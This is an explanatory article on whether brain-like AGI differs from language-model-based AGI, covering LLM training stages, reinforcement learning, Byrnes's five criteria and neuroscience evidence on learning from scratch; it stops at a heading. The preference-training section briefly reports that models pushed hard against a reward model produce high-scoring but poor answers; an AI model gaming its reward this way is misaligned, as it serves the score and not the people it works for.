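# Brain-like AGI and language-model-based AGI: the criteria that separate them and whether the division holds

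## Language models, reinforcement learning and the brain-like alternative

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would use the main learning and reasoning algorithms of the human brain. Engineers might copy those algorithms from neuroscience or discover them independently, and the system would not need simulated neurons or human motives. People usually contrast it with LLM-based AGI, which developers would build by extending today's large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has made the most explicit case that the two differ in kind. He says a brain-like system would learn from scratch, keep learning throughout its life, plan with a model of the world and be guided by a built-in reward function. He thinks language models lack this combination of features, while others think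 they are already acquiring it.

Comparing brain-like AGI with language-model-based AGI requires some knowledge of how language models work and of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that most of the terms used for brain-like AGI come from.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network whose basic task is to predict text. It usually uses the transformer design, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The network then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. It repeats these steps until the model outputs a special end token, which takes several hundred rounds for a page-long answer.

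A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Weights set how strongly one unit in the network influences another, and they hold what the model learned in training. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to the news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). Activations are temporary values that the network computes as it processes a particular text, so they change from one text to the next while the weights stay the same.

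A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. It includes the user's messages, any attached documents and the model's own output so far. Developers normally freeze the weights before release, so whatever a model learns during a conversation exists only in the window and in the activations that follow from it. All of this is lost when the session ends, unless other software saves notes and puts them back into the window next time. This is still a kind of learning, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given a few invented words and their meanings can use them correctly for the rest of the session.

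### How developers train one

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers start with random weights and run enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, through the network. After each batch, they adjust the weights slightly so that the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 1.61 at 20%, 0.69 at 50% and zero at 100%. The procedure has no separate objective for answering questions or being useful.

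Pretraining produces a base model, which is strange to talk to. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a deadline under a gambling law, like a web page of loosely related facts. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

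Most of that change in manner begins with instruction tuning. Developers still train the model to predict the next token, but on example questions with good answers. They calculate the penalty only on the answer's tokens, so the model is not trained to write users' questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models.

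Training on preferences works on whole answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and say which they like better, or another AI model does the comparing for them. From these comparisons developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered so that its output is a single score. The training assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

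P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, judges have a 50% chance of preferring either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Once the reward model predicts the judges well enough, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what people want, so a model trained hard to raise it will end up writing high-scoring answers that read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output drifts from what it produced before RL.

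In the newest stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program takes over the grading. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Lambert and colleagues coined the term in autumn 2024, when they used about 10,000 prompts to improve Tülu 3's mathematics and other core skills. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous, took 147,000 GPU hours of RL (a GPU hour is one hour's work by one AI chip), about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. The share has grown since. By 2026 a single experiment on how RL scales could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Several laboratories had also begun to train specialist models, each with heavy RL in its own field, and then teach one final model to match them all; Kimi K3 learned from nine such specialists. Describing language models as systems that merely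 imitate text is therefore much less accurate for these models than it was for those of 2020.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns from reward signals which actions to take. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy, which is the rule that maps states to actions, starts out random, so the temperature fluctuates. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm makes actions that tend to precede reward more likely, until the policy is to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

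A thermostat gets its reward quickly. A chess player gets one result after perhaps forty moves, and needs some way of telling in mid-game whether things are going well. That is the purpose of the value function, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the total reward that an agent can expect from a given state onwards if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

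The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent has a small incentive to reach rewards sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count.

Nobody gives the agent the value function; it has to learn it. It could wait until the end of each game and compare the result with its estimates. Temporal-difference learning is faster because it corrects the estimate after every step. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r on the way. The prediction error is

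δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms are the new estimate of the value of state s, made after the agent has taken one step, and the last term is the old estimate. If V(s) = 0.5, r = 0, γ = 0.9 and V(s′) = 0.8, then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. The agent adds a fraction of this error to the old estimate. If the fraction is a tenth, V(s) rises from 0.5 to 0.522. The estimate rises even though the step brought no reward, because the agent reached a better state than the old estimate implied.

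Repeating these corrections carries information about a reward back to the states that lead to it. Murphy works through a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at the far end, using γ = 0.9 and applying each correction in full. After the first attempt, only the last square has a positive value, 1 for stepping towards the goal. After the second, the middle square has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the first square has 0.81. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the mathematics of this method in the 1980s, years before neuroscientists connected it with dopamine.

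An actor-critic system learns a policy (the actor), which chooses actions, together with a value function (the critic), which estimates value. An actor can learn from rewards alone, but rewards are noisy, and a lucky run strengthens the poor moves in it along with the good ones. With a critic, the algorithm strengthens an action only to the extent that the outcome exceeded the critic's estimate, which gives the actor a steadier signal.

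The methods described so far are model-free. The agent stores estimates of how much reward its actions have brought, and it doesn't need to predict their effects. In model-based RL, the agent also learns to predict how the world will respond to its actions, and it uses those predictions to choose among them. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on eating, gives the example of morning coffee. Someone who stops at the same shop every day on the way to work is probably acting from habit, which model-free learning describes well. If the shop is closed for maintenance one day, habit doesn't help, and the person has to think of another way to get coffee, such as making it at home.

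*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes a trade-off between model-free and model-based systems. A model-free system looks up a stored value, which takes little computation, but it cannot adjust to a change in the world until it has experienced the consequences. A model-based system can adjust at once, but it must search through possible futures, which takes much more computation. A learned model can also reduce how much real experience an agent needs, because the agent can try actions in simulation. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero plans in roughly this way.

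RL on a language model is unusual by textbook standards. The thermostat starts with a random policy, whereas the language model has already been pretrained. In the standard set-up for preference training, as Lambert describes it, the prompts come from a fixed collection and the model's answer does not affect which prompt comes next. The whole answer receives one reward, with no discounting, so several hundred tokens count as a single action. Some algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), do train a critic as well. But the loop in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next is mostly missing unless developers train the model over many turns, for instance as an agent that runs code, reads the result and tries again.

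### What people mean by AGI

The term AGI was once confined to technical papers, but its meaning has since shifted, as Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Byrnes's FAQ *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) sets a demanding standard. Someone could give such an AI seed capital and tell it to found a company, and it would build the firm and run it for years without human intervention, as skilfully as the most competent human chief executive working remotely. It could also invent new science from scratch and learn to pilot an unfamiliar robot with very little practice. The claim that AGI will be brain-like refers to AI that meets this standard.

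*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a less demanding standard, counting an AI as general if it matches the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's cognitive skills. It adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people to give a score from 0 to 100%. GPT-5, the newer of the two models in the study, did not reach 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes this to the model's uneven abilities, since the standard requires parity in every area, and warns that a test long used on humans may not measure the same thing in a machine.

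Some people set no explicit bar for AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Even a fixed test can leave room for argument, because scores can depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Someone could accept Huang's statement and still agree with Byrnes, because an AI might pass every such test and still be unable to run a company.

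### The dispute

Some researchers, including Byrnes, expect AGI to come from a different kind of algorithm. Several are well funded, but they disagree about what is missing from language models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is pursuing world models, which are learned representations that predict how a situation will develop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on RL, has raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn from their own experience and never imitate human data. They all object to how language models learn. The news site Transformer compares a new driver in Florida, who can get a licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, with Waymo's driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Waymo's system is not a language model, so the comparison is evidence against current machine learning in general.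 Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, doubts even that. He suggests that people may be no better at learning overall, and only better at learning what matters in a human world, because evolution gave them a head start.

The opposing view is that language models are gaining the supposedly distinctive features one at a time. *Real AGI* (2024), an essay whose author has studied the brain for more than two decades, lists reasoning, reflection, autonomy and continuous learning as the missing pieces, and describes each as relatively easy to add compared with building the language model. It matches four kinds of human learning with counterparts in a language-model agent: working memory with the context window, habits and general knowledge with weight updates, memory of particular events with a searchable store of text, and dopamine-driven learning with RL during use. By its count, agents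 in 2024 had one of the four and a fraction of another. Commenters objected that the main difficulty would be connecting these components, since the connections would have to be learned. The author had worked on two such projects and agreed that they had been a nightmare, but expected language models to be much easier to connect, because a generally capable component can interpret whatever the others send it.

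A commenter on Byrnes's FAQ argued that a language model with a longer context window, more senses, a robot body and better reasoning would come to resemble the new intelligent species that Byrnes describes, with no sharp break along the way. The commenter accepts Byrnes's description of what AGI will be able to do and disagrees only about how it will be reached. The description cannot settle that disagreement because it doesn't specify which algorithm would produce those abilities.

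The two routes might also join if language models find any big ideas that are still missing. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two are missing at about 50%. Marblestone suggested to Transformer that scaling could solve continual learning indirectly, by producing an AI researcher that solves it. He doubts that this will happen soon, because he thinks language models will have difficulty working outside the paradigm that produced them. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

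## How brain-like AGI is defined, and the tests that follow

Byrnes first defined brain-like AGI in early 2022, in an introductory series of posts on AI safety that he has since revised. Something about the human brain and its surroundings gives people common sense and the ability to figure things out. He calls an AGI brain-like if its code uses similar algorithmic ingredients and can therefore do the same kinds of intelligent things "for the same underlying reasons". An AI that ran a company as well as the best human chief executive would count as brain-like only if it used roughly the same methods as a brain.

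### What Byrnes requires and what he leaves out

Much of Byrnes's definition lists things that brain-like AGI doesn't need. He doesn't expect engineers to copy every part of the brain, because people manage without many of them. Some highly intelligent people have no sense of smell or have been paralysed from birth, some adults live independently without a cerebellum, and some hold down jobs with only one hemisphere. Brain-like AGI therefore differs from whole brain emulation, which would simulate an entire brain in detail. It also doesn't need spiking neurons, which communicate in brief electrical pulses, and Byrnes thinks ordinary silicon chips would be adequate.

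Byrnes also leaves out evolutionary search. Evolution produced the brain's learning algorithms, but he expects programmers to write an AGI's learning algorithms, much as they do in machine-learning projects now. The program would then build a large model from experience, perhaps with trillions of adjustable numbers. The definition doesn't depend on whether the result would be conscious.

The definition of brain-like AGI does not require human motives. In Byrnes's account, the brain has a mostly inborn Steering Subsystem that supplies rewards and reflexes, and a Learning Subsystem that learns from scratch. Programmers could reproduce the Learning Subsystem and attach any reward function to it, so the AGI might think like a person without sharing any human motives. Byrnes considers this outcome likely, which is one reason he treats brain-like AGI as a safety problem.

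These omissions are not enough to identify a brain-like algorithm. When readers pressed him on this, Byrnes said the "biggest single thing" is whether the algorithm is actor-critic model-based RL, which plans with a world model and judges the results with a learned critic. He warned that the category is broad, with perhaps a thousand different designs, and that he could promise little that would hold for all of them.

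The actor-critic test is better at ruling systems out than ruling them in, because a system can belong to that category without being a brain-like AGI. DeepMind's MuZero belongs to it, for example, but only plays games. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) describes brain-like AGI as a not-yet-invented member of the same category, with safety problems closer to MuZero's than to those of language models, but not exactly like either.

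Byrnes uses two definitions of brain-like AGI. The general one covers whatever algorithms give people their intelligence. The specific one, actor-critic model-based RL, assumes that the brain works this way, which could turn out to be false. If human thinking made little use of RL, an AGI built on actor-critic model-based RL would meet the specific definition but not the general one. Nobody can yet check an AI system against the general definition, because the brain's algorithms aren't fully known.

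The general definition also makes one of Byrnes's conclusions true automatically, that brain-like algorithms can reach AGI. He says they are by definition capable of every intelligent thing that people and human societies do. This doesn't show that anyone will manage to build them, or that other algorithms will fail to reach AGI.

### Brain-like, prosaic and other

Byrnes sorts possible AGI algorithms into three categories. "Brain-like" is the one just described, "prosaic" means similar to today's most impressive deep neural networks, and "other" covers everything else. LLM-based AGI would count as prosaic.

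He compares the three with guesses someone might have made in 1870 about whether future aircraft would resemble birds, the best airships of the day, or neither. Each guess would have been partly right. The Wright brothers took a great deal from large soaring birds, though not the flapping. They also used propellers, which airships already had, and added many ideas of their own.

Byrnes acknowledges that the same thing could happen with AI. If deep networks turn out to be unable to do something important, he expects somebody to combine them with a component that can. People could then have a "pointless semantic debate" about whether the combined system was still prosaic. He drew up his three categories for planning safety research, and they are useful for that, but they include no rule for classifying hybrids.

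Byrnes counts brain-like AGI as a kind of machine learning, because most of its abilities would come from large-scale learning algorithms. His definition allows it to run on the same software and chips as a language model, but he expects the change of algorithm to be much bigger than the change from recurrent networks, which processed text one step at a time, to transformers. He considers "today's machine learning" too broad a term to compare with the brain. He sees hardly any overlap between the safety problems of brain-like AGI and those of language models, but substantial overlap with those of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning.

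### How the definition has changed

In the July 2024 version of the series, Byrnes sorted the ingredients of brain-like AGI by how common they were in popular machine learning. Some were universal, such as learning algorithms. RL, learning by prediction and explicit planning were each present in only some systems. Others were mostly or totally missing, such as the ability to form a thought like "I'm going to the store", which combines an immediate action with short-term and long-term predictions and a flexible plan. The world model behind such a thought also lets a person reason about causes, about what might have happened instead and about their own thinking.

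A reader asked whether a language-model agent that plans in a written chain of thought might already do this. Byrnes deleted the whole passage. He said he still believed something like it was true, but that it would take some work to pin down and wasn't very relevant to the post. He wrote instead that some of his assumptions also apply to existing algorithms, but that nobody has yet invented the whole architecture, with all its parts and the connections between them.

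That deletion removed Byrnes's clearest example of an ingredient that current systems lack, and it made his claim harder to refute. Even if someone found every ingredient in some language model, Byrnes could still answer that the connections were wrong. He may well be right, since people who have built agents from separate components also found the connections the hardest part. But nobody can test his answer without a description of the right connections. The actor-critic design describes some of them. The world model predicts, the critic evaluates the prediction, and actual rewards correct the critic.

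The rest of the series changed less. A large revision about eighteen months after the one in July 2024 kept the same abstract, and Byrnes still described the brain as running a variation on model-based RL that nobody has invented yet. He added more about language models, which he called officially off-topic but kept having to mention.

By then, Byrnes mainly contrasted reward with imitation, most fully in *Foom & Doom 2*. Suppose an AI produces an output that is part of a skilful plan. If the AI is a language model, Byrnes says, 99% of the explanation is that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. If it is a brain-like AGI, 99% of the explanation is that the output belongs to a plan the AI wants to carry out, and that it wants to do so because of its past and present rewards.

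The two systems differ in how observation leads to action. During a language model's pretraining, the observation that the next letter is "a" turns directly into the behaviour of writing "a". Byrnes argues that a brain can predict the sights and sounds of another person's actions, but has no straightforward way to translate them into the muscle commands it needs to act itself. People imitate one another only when something makes them want to. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

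The 99% figure depends on Byrnes's choice to measure how far each stage of training narrows down the possible outputs. By this measure, raising the chance of a correct proof from practically nothing to one in a thousand contributes far more than raising it from 1% to 30%, even though only the later improvement makes the model useful. He adds that his rule of thumb may fail if RLVR grows large enough. How much of a current model's ability comes from imitation is a question for experiments.

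The contrast with imitation mostly follows from what Byrnes had said since 2022, because if all of a system's competent behaviour comes from reward, none of it comes from imitation. But the contrast changes how one important kind of hybrid is classified, a language model pretrained on human text and then converted into an actor-critic system that plans with a world model. This hybrid would be brain-like by Byrnes's "biggest single thing" criterion but not by *Foom & Doom 2*, where he writes that brain-like AGI involves no imitative learning whatsoever.

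### How others draw the line

LeCun's proposal is the closest to Byrnes's. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) asks how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals. It proposes an architecture of six modules, summarised in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. One module perceives the environment, a world model predicts what will happen, a cost module scores the possibilities and an actor chooses what to do. A short-term memory keeps track of events, and a "configurator" adjusts the other modules for each task.

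LeCun divides the cost module into hardwired costs and a critic that the system trains. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* gives hunger, thirst, pain and fear as the equivalents of the hardwired costs in humans and animals. The two parts closely match Byrnes's built-in reward function and learned value function, except that LeCun's system tries to lower a cost and Byrnes's tries to raise a reward.

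LeCun and Byrnes differ in emphasis. More than half of LeCun's paper is about the world model, according to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a commentary on the proposal. LeCun keeps returning to video and self-driving cars, and wants most of the modules to be deep networks trained by gradient descent, the method of small corrections that developers also use to train language models. For him the essential features are a learned world model, planning with it, and hardwired costs. Byrnes puts more weight on where the rewards come from.

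Marblestone's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* (Asterisk, 2025) goes further in that direction. It divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have substantially mastered the first two but barely explored the third, where they have the most to learn from the brain. He describes Byrnes's predicted architecture as continuous model-based RL, and says any brain-like AGI would need at least a simple steering subsystem.

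Byrnes also explains why a simple one might not be enough. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire will probably feel shame. The Steering Subsystem produces the unpleasant signal, but evolution can't have given it the concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that learned circuits called Thought Assessors solve this problem. Each circuit learns to predict one inborn reaction from whatever the Learning Subsystem is currently representing. Once its predictions are good, a learned concept can trigger the reaction. One Thought Assessor, the critic, estimates how rewarding a thought is overall. Byrnes suggests that there may be hundreds or thousands of others, for reactions such as crying, fleeing or getting goosebumps. Most RL systems have a single reward score and nothing comparable to these other assessors.

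In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) put more weight on where the data come from. Language models learn mainly from what people have written, whereas the agents Silver and Sutton propose would learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Such an agent would have one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations. It would observe and act on its environment directly, plan around the effects of its actions, and receive rewards that measure real consequences. In their example of a cake recipe, the reward would depend on whether someone who ate the cake found it tasty, rather than on an expert's judgment of the recipe beforehand.

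These features resemble Byrnes's, but Silver and Sutton's requirements are looser. They define RL as learning by trial and error to achieve a goal, and they explicitly include systems that adapt in context with their weights unchanged. The reward function doesn't have to be fixed in advance. For a user who wants to get fit, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then change how it combines them if the user was dissatisfied. Silver and Sutton don't require learning from scratch either. One of their main examples, DeepMind's AlphaProof, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs from human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more through RL. In 2025 they thought the change they describe might already have begun in language models.

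Sutton's own position is stricter. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, summarised a podcast interview in which Sutton objected even to using pretraining as a starting point for RL, because it introduces human bias. He compared this to AlphaGo, which started from human games of Go and lost to AlphaZero, which saw none. Sutton's ideal agent is always learning, and some of its rewards are internal, such as curiosity or fun.

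Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, replied that evolution gives animal brains a powerful starting state. His example is a zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth and could not do so if it began by twitching its muscles at random. Language models get their starting state from imitating internet documents, so he calls them ghosts and describes pretraining as "our crappy evolution". If he is right, learning from scratch is a poor description of brains.

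Byrnes applies learning from scratch only to the Learning Subsystem, so he can attribute a newborn zebra's running to inborn circuits elsewhere in the brain. This weakens the zebra as evidence against him. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Patel also argued to Karpathy that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. In his view, evolution must therefore have supplied more a way of learning than the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that DNA encodes learning algorithms that take over after birth, but still thought that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing.

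Karpathy and Byrnes disagree more deeply about RL. Karpathy told Patel that people use it for simple motor tasks and hardly at all for problem-solving. If so, an AGI that reasoned by model-based RL would have the features on Byrnes's list without thinking as people do. Karpathy does think language models lack some things, including a counterpart to sleep, when he believes the brain distils the day's experience into lasting changes. But he doesn't assume the division is permanent. Developers might make language models, which he calls ghosts, more like animals over time, and the difference would then have been only "a matter of initialization", or the two might stay as different as planes and birds.

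### Five criteria, each with two readings

Byrnes's specific claims yield five testable criteria. Each needs a weak and a strong reading, because people who disagree about whether language models have a feature often mean different things by it. Even the strong reading must be one that a person would pass if Byrnes is right about the brain, or it would measure something other than resemblance to the brain.

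Byrnes says a system learns from scratch if it starts with no useful content, as a randomly initialised network does. He distinguishes this from plasticity, which only means that something in the brain can change lastingly. Practically every program stores values that change, and a video game can track a player's health without learning anything. Language models meet this version of the criterion because their weights start out random. Sutton's objection to pretraining suggests a stronger version, in which the system must also learn without a ready-made collection of human text.

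**Continual learning.** At a minimum, this means improving within a single conversation. Silver and Sutton define RL broadly enough to include that, but the agents they propose would carry what they learn from one task to the next for months or years. Byrnes wants a system that generates ideas, selects the ones that work and keeps building on them. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and scientists leave refuted ideas out of the next textbook. In 2025 he saw nothing analogous in the public models. He expects a brain-like AGI to change its weights constantly, but a test can check what the system retains without specifying where it is stored. Choosing the test material is harder because, as Byrnes points out, no particular task can easily show whether an AI is learning a new field on the fly, since it may already know how to do the task. Testing it on invented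 subjects reduces that problem.

A language model that writes out the likely results of several options before choosing one is doing model-based RL in a loose sense. The actor-critic version has further requirements, including a critic that judges far-sighted plans before any reward arrives. The written reasoning alone can't show that the system has such a critic, or that it determines the choice. To test this, researchers have to intervene inside the system and see whether its behaviour changes.

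**A built-in reward function.** In a brain-like AGI, rewards would have to build all the behaviour from nothing. Byrnes says that MuZero would produce random outputs forever if its reward function always returned zero. A language model, by contrast, writes fluent text after pretraining, before it has received any reward. Preference training adds a reward function, but Byrnes compares its effect to "a gentle thumb on the scale", because it selects among behaviours the model already has.

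**Competence that does not come from imitation.** Even the strong reading allows a system to learn from people. Karpathy gives the example of a learner who receives a mathematics problem with a person's worked solution and earns a reward for solving the problem. The learner can study and use the solution but is not trained to reproduce it word for word. Pretraining and instruction tuning do train a language model to reproduce text word for word.

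| Criterion | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | The main network starts with random weights and gets all its content from training. | Starting from random weights, the system becomes generally competent through its own experience, with no earlier stage of training on a collection of human text. |
| Continual learning | The system gets better at something new during use, by any means, including in-context learning. | The system keeps what it learns after the session ends. It can master a long series of invented subjects, each of which depends on the one before, and discard beliefs that prove wrong. |
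| Model-based RL | The system has learned from rewards, and it considers the likely results of its actions before choosing, for instance in written reasoning. | A learned world model predicts results and a learned critic estimates their value. Altering the prediction or the estimate inside the system changes what it does. |
| Built-in reward function | A program or a reward model outside the main network scores its behaviour during training. | The reward function keeps supplying rewards during use, and all purposeful behaviour depends on it. An identical system whose reward was always zero would never develop any. |
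| Competence that does not come from imitation | RL gives the system at least some abilities that it did not have after imitative learning. | The system becomes competent although no stage of its training turns predictions of human behaviour directly into its own behaviour. |

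## What neuroscience says about the brain side of the definition

All five criteria rest on claims about how human brains work. If brains don't meet one of them, that criterion can't separate brain-like AGI from language models, even if language models do badly on it. Neuroscientists disagree about several of these claims. The oldest disagreement, about learning from scratch, overlaps with the nature-nurture debate.

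### The two subsystems

Byrnes proposes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026) that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch. This part, the Learning Subsystem, consists of the cortex (including the hippocampus), the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back of the head. The cortex and striatum take up about 80% of the brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10%. Most of the remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which works from birth. In 2024, Byrnes lowered his original estimate of 96% after deciding that two deeper structures, the thalamus and the pallidum, did not wholly belong in the Learning Subsystem.

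A brain region starts with no useful content if its outputs help the animal no more often than chance until it has learned something. Genes can still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each area learns. Byrnes would accept even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex. The learning also doesn't have to be about the outside world. He imagines a bird that can recognise a good song from birth but has to learn to sing one, which it could do by trial and error. People would still call its song innate.

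The Steering Subsystem contains a species' innate reactions. *Two subsystems*, the next post in Byrnes's series, gives the example of an undernourished animal, whose Steering Subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain. The Steering Subsystem also has its own senses. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird is coming. Byrnes argues that genes cannot connect the escape circuit to the visual cortex, because no one can know in advance which cortical neurons, if any, will come to represent that shape. The brainstem therefore needs a separate visual detector with fixed wiring.

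Byrnes also compares species by how much of the brain the telencephalon, which contains most of the Learning Subsystem, takes up. The share is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. He thinks this suggests that flexible intelligence needs a large learning system. But volume alone can't show how much of a region's structure is inborn.

### Cortical uniformity and rewired ferrets

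A better argument rests on the cortex's tissue, which is broadly similar across the areas that handle vision, hearing, language and planning. Byrnes infers that these areas all run more or less the same algorithm and do different jobs because they receive different inputs and training signals. He compares them to transformers, which can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements. He can't see how a uniform cortex could do so many things without learning them.

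The cortex is only approximately uniform. Most of it has between three and six layers, and researchers can distinguish about 180 areas. Byrnes regards these differences as different settings of a single algorithm. He points out that three-layer cortex changes gradually into six-layer cortex and that the tissue works at every point in between, which would be surprising if the two ran unrelated algorithms.

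Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested how much input shapes a cortical area by rewiring newborn ferrets. The researchers removed the normal targets of the eye's nerve fibres and cut off the auditory thalamus from its usual input. The fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex. In 2000, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported that neurons there responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do. The neurons also formed a map of those angles, though a less orderly one than normal.

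Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur then tested whether the ferrets could use this pathway to see. They rewired one hemisphere and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds, showing the lights only to the normal hemisphere. When they later showed lights to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets responded to them as lights.

These experiments are good evidence that input determines much of what a cortical area does. They do not show that the area starts with random connections, because it might start with an inborn circuit that suits any sense. The untidy map also suggests that auditory and visual cortex differ somewhat from the start.

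### The case for inborn structure

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, accepts that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring but draws the opposite lesson, arguing that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. Colts can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Evolution should favour innate ability. If one species has 98% of its adult ability at birth, and another has 50% and needs a month to catch up but ends up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second.

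Zador also puts numbers on the point Patel made to Karpathy, that the genome is too small to list a brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes allows a whole byte per letter.) A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need

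10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador concludes that the genome contains compact wiring rules, which produce circuits that either work immediately or learn very fast. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a 2024 follow-up, models this as two nested loops, with learning inside evolution. The small genome linking the two loops favours simple circuits that an animal can reuse.

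Byrnes also argues from the genome's limited size. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many different combinations. He doubts that a genome of under a gigabyte could specify each cell's connections, so he thinks the fine wiring is random. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of a similar structure. If the mixing is random, evolution could not have built in how to interpret the mixed signals, so the cells that receive them must learn it. The argument is strong for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex. A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that some cortical areas lack the relevant cells, and that connections between cortical layers are quite specific in the areas that have them.

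Much of Zador's evidence doesn't contradict Byrnes, who can attribute inborn behaviour to the brainstem, as he can with Karpathy's zebra. Byrnes objects that Zador's paper never considers whether the cortex and brainstem might differ radically in how they learn. Their main disagreement is about whether the cortex contains anything useful before it learns.

Faces are a harder case. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. Zador suggests that inborn circuitry for faces provides a scaffold for learning to recognise particular people. Byrnes thinks that the brainstem makes babies look at faces and the cortex learns from what they see. Either account could explain why adults have an area of cortex specialised for faces, where damage permanently impairs face recognition.

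Developmental psychologists have also found signs of what Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, an early understanding of objects, agents, number and space. In *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers* (2009), Izard and colleagues tested newborns who were about two days old on average. The babies heard sequences of 4 or 12 syllables while looking at pictures of 4 or 12 objects, and they looked longer when the numbers matched.

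Byrnes asks three questions about any such finding: whether the effect is real, whether the baby could have learned it, and which part of the brain produces it. His caution about the first is reasonable. Respected books say that newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, but babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Learning is hard to rule out because even a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds. The number experiment is better evidence than most because two-day-old babies have had far less time to learn, but it can't identify the part of the brain responsible. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. If they are right, a newborn's gaze is weak evidence of any knowledge in its cortex.

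### Activity before any experience

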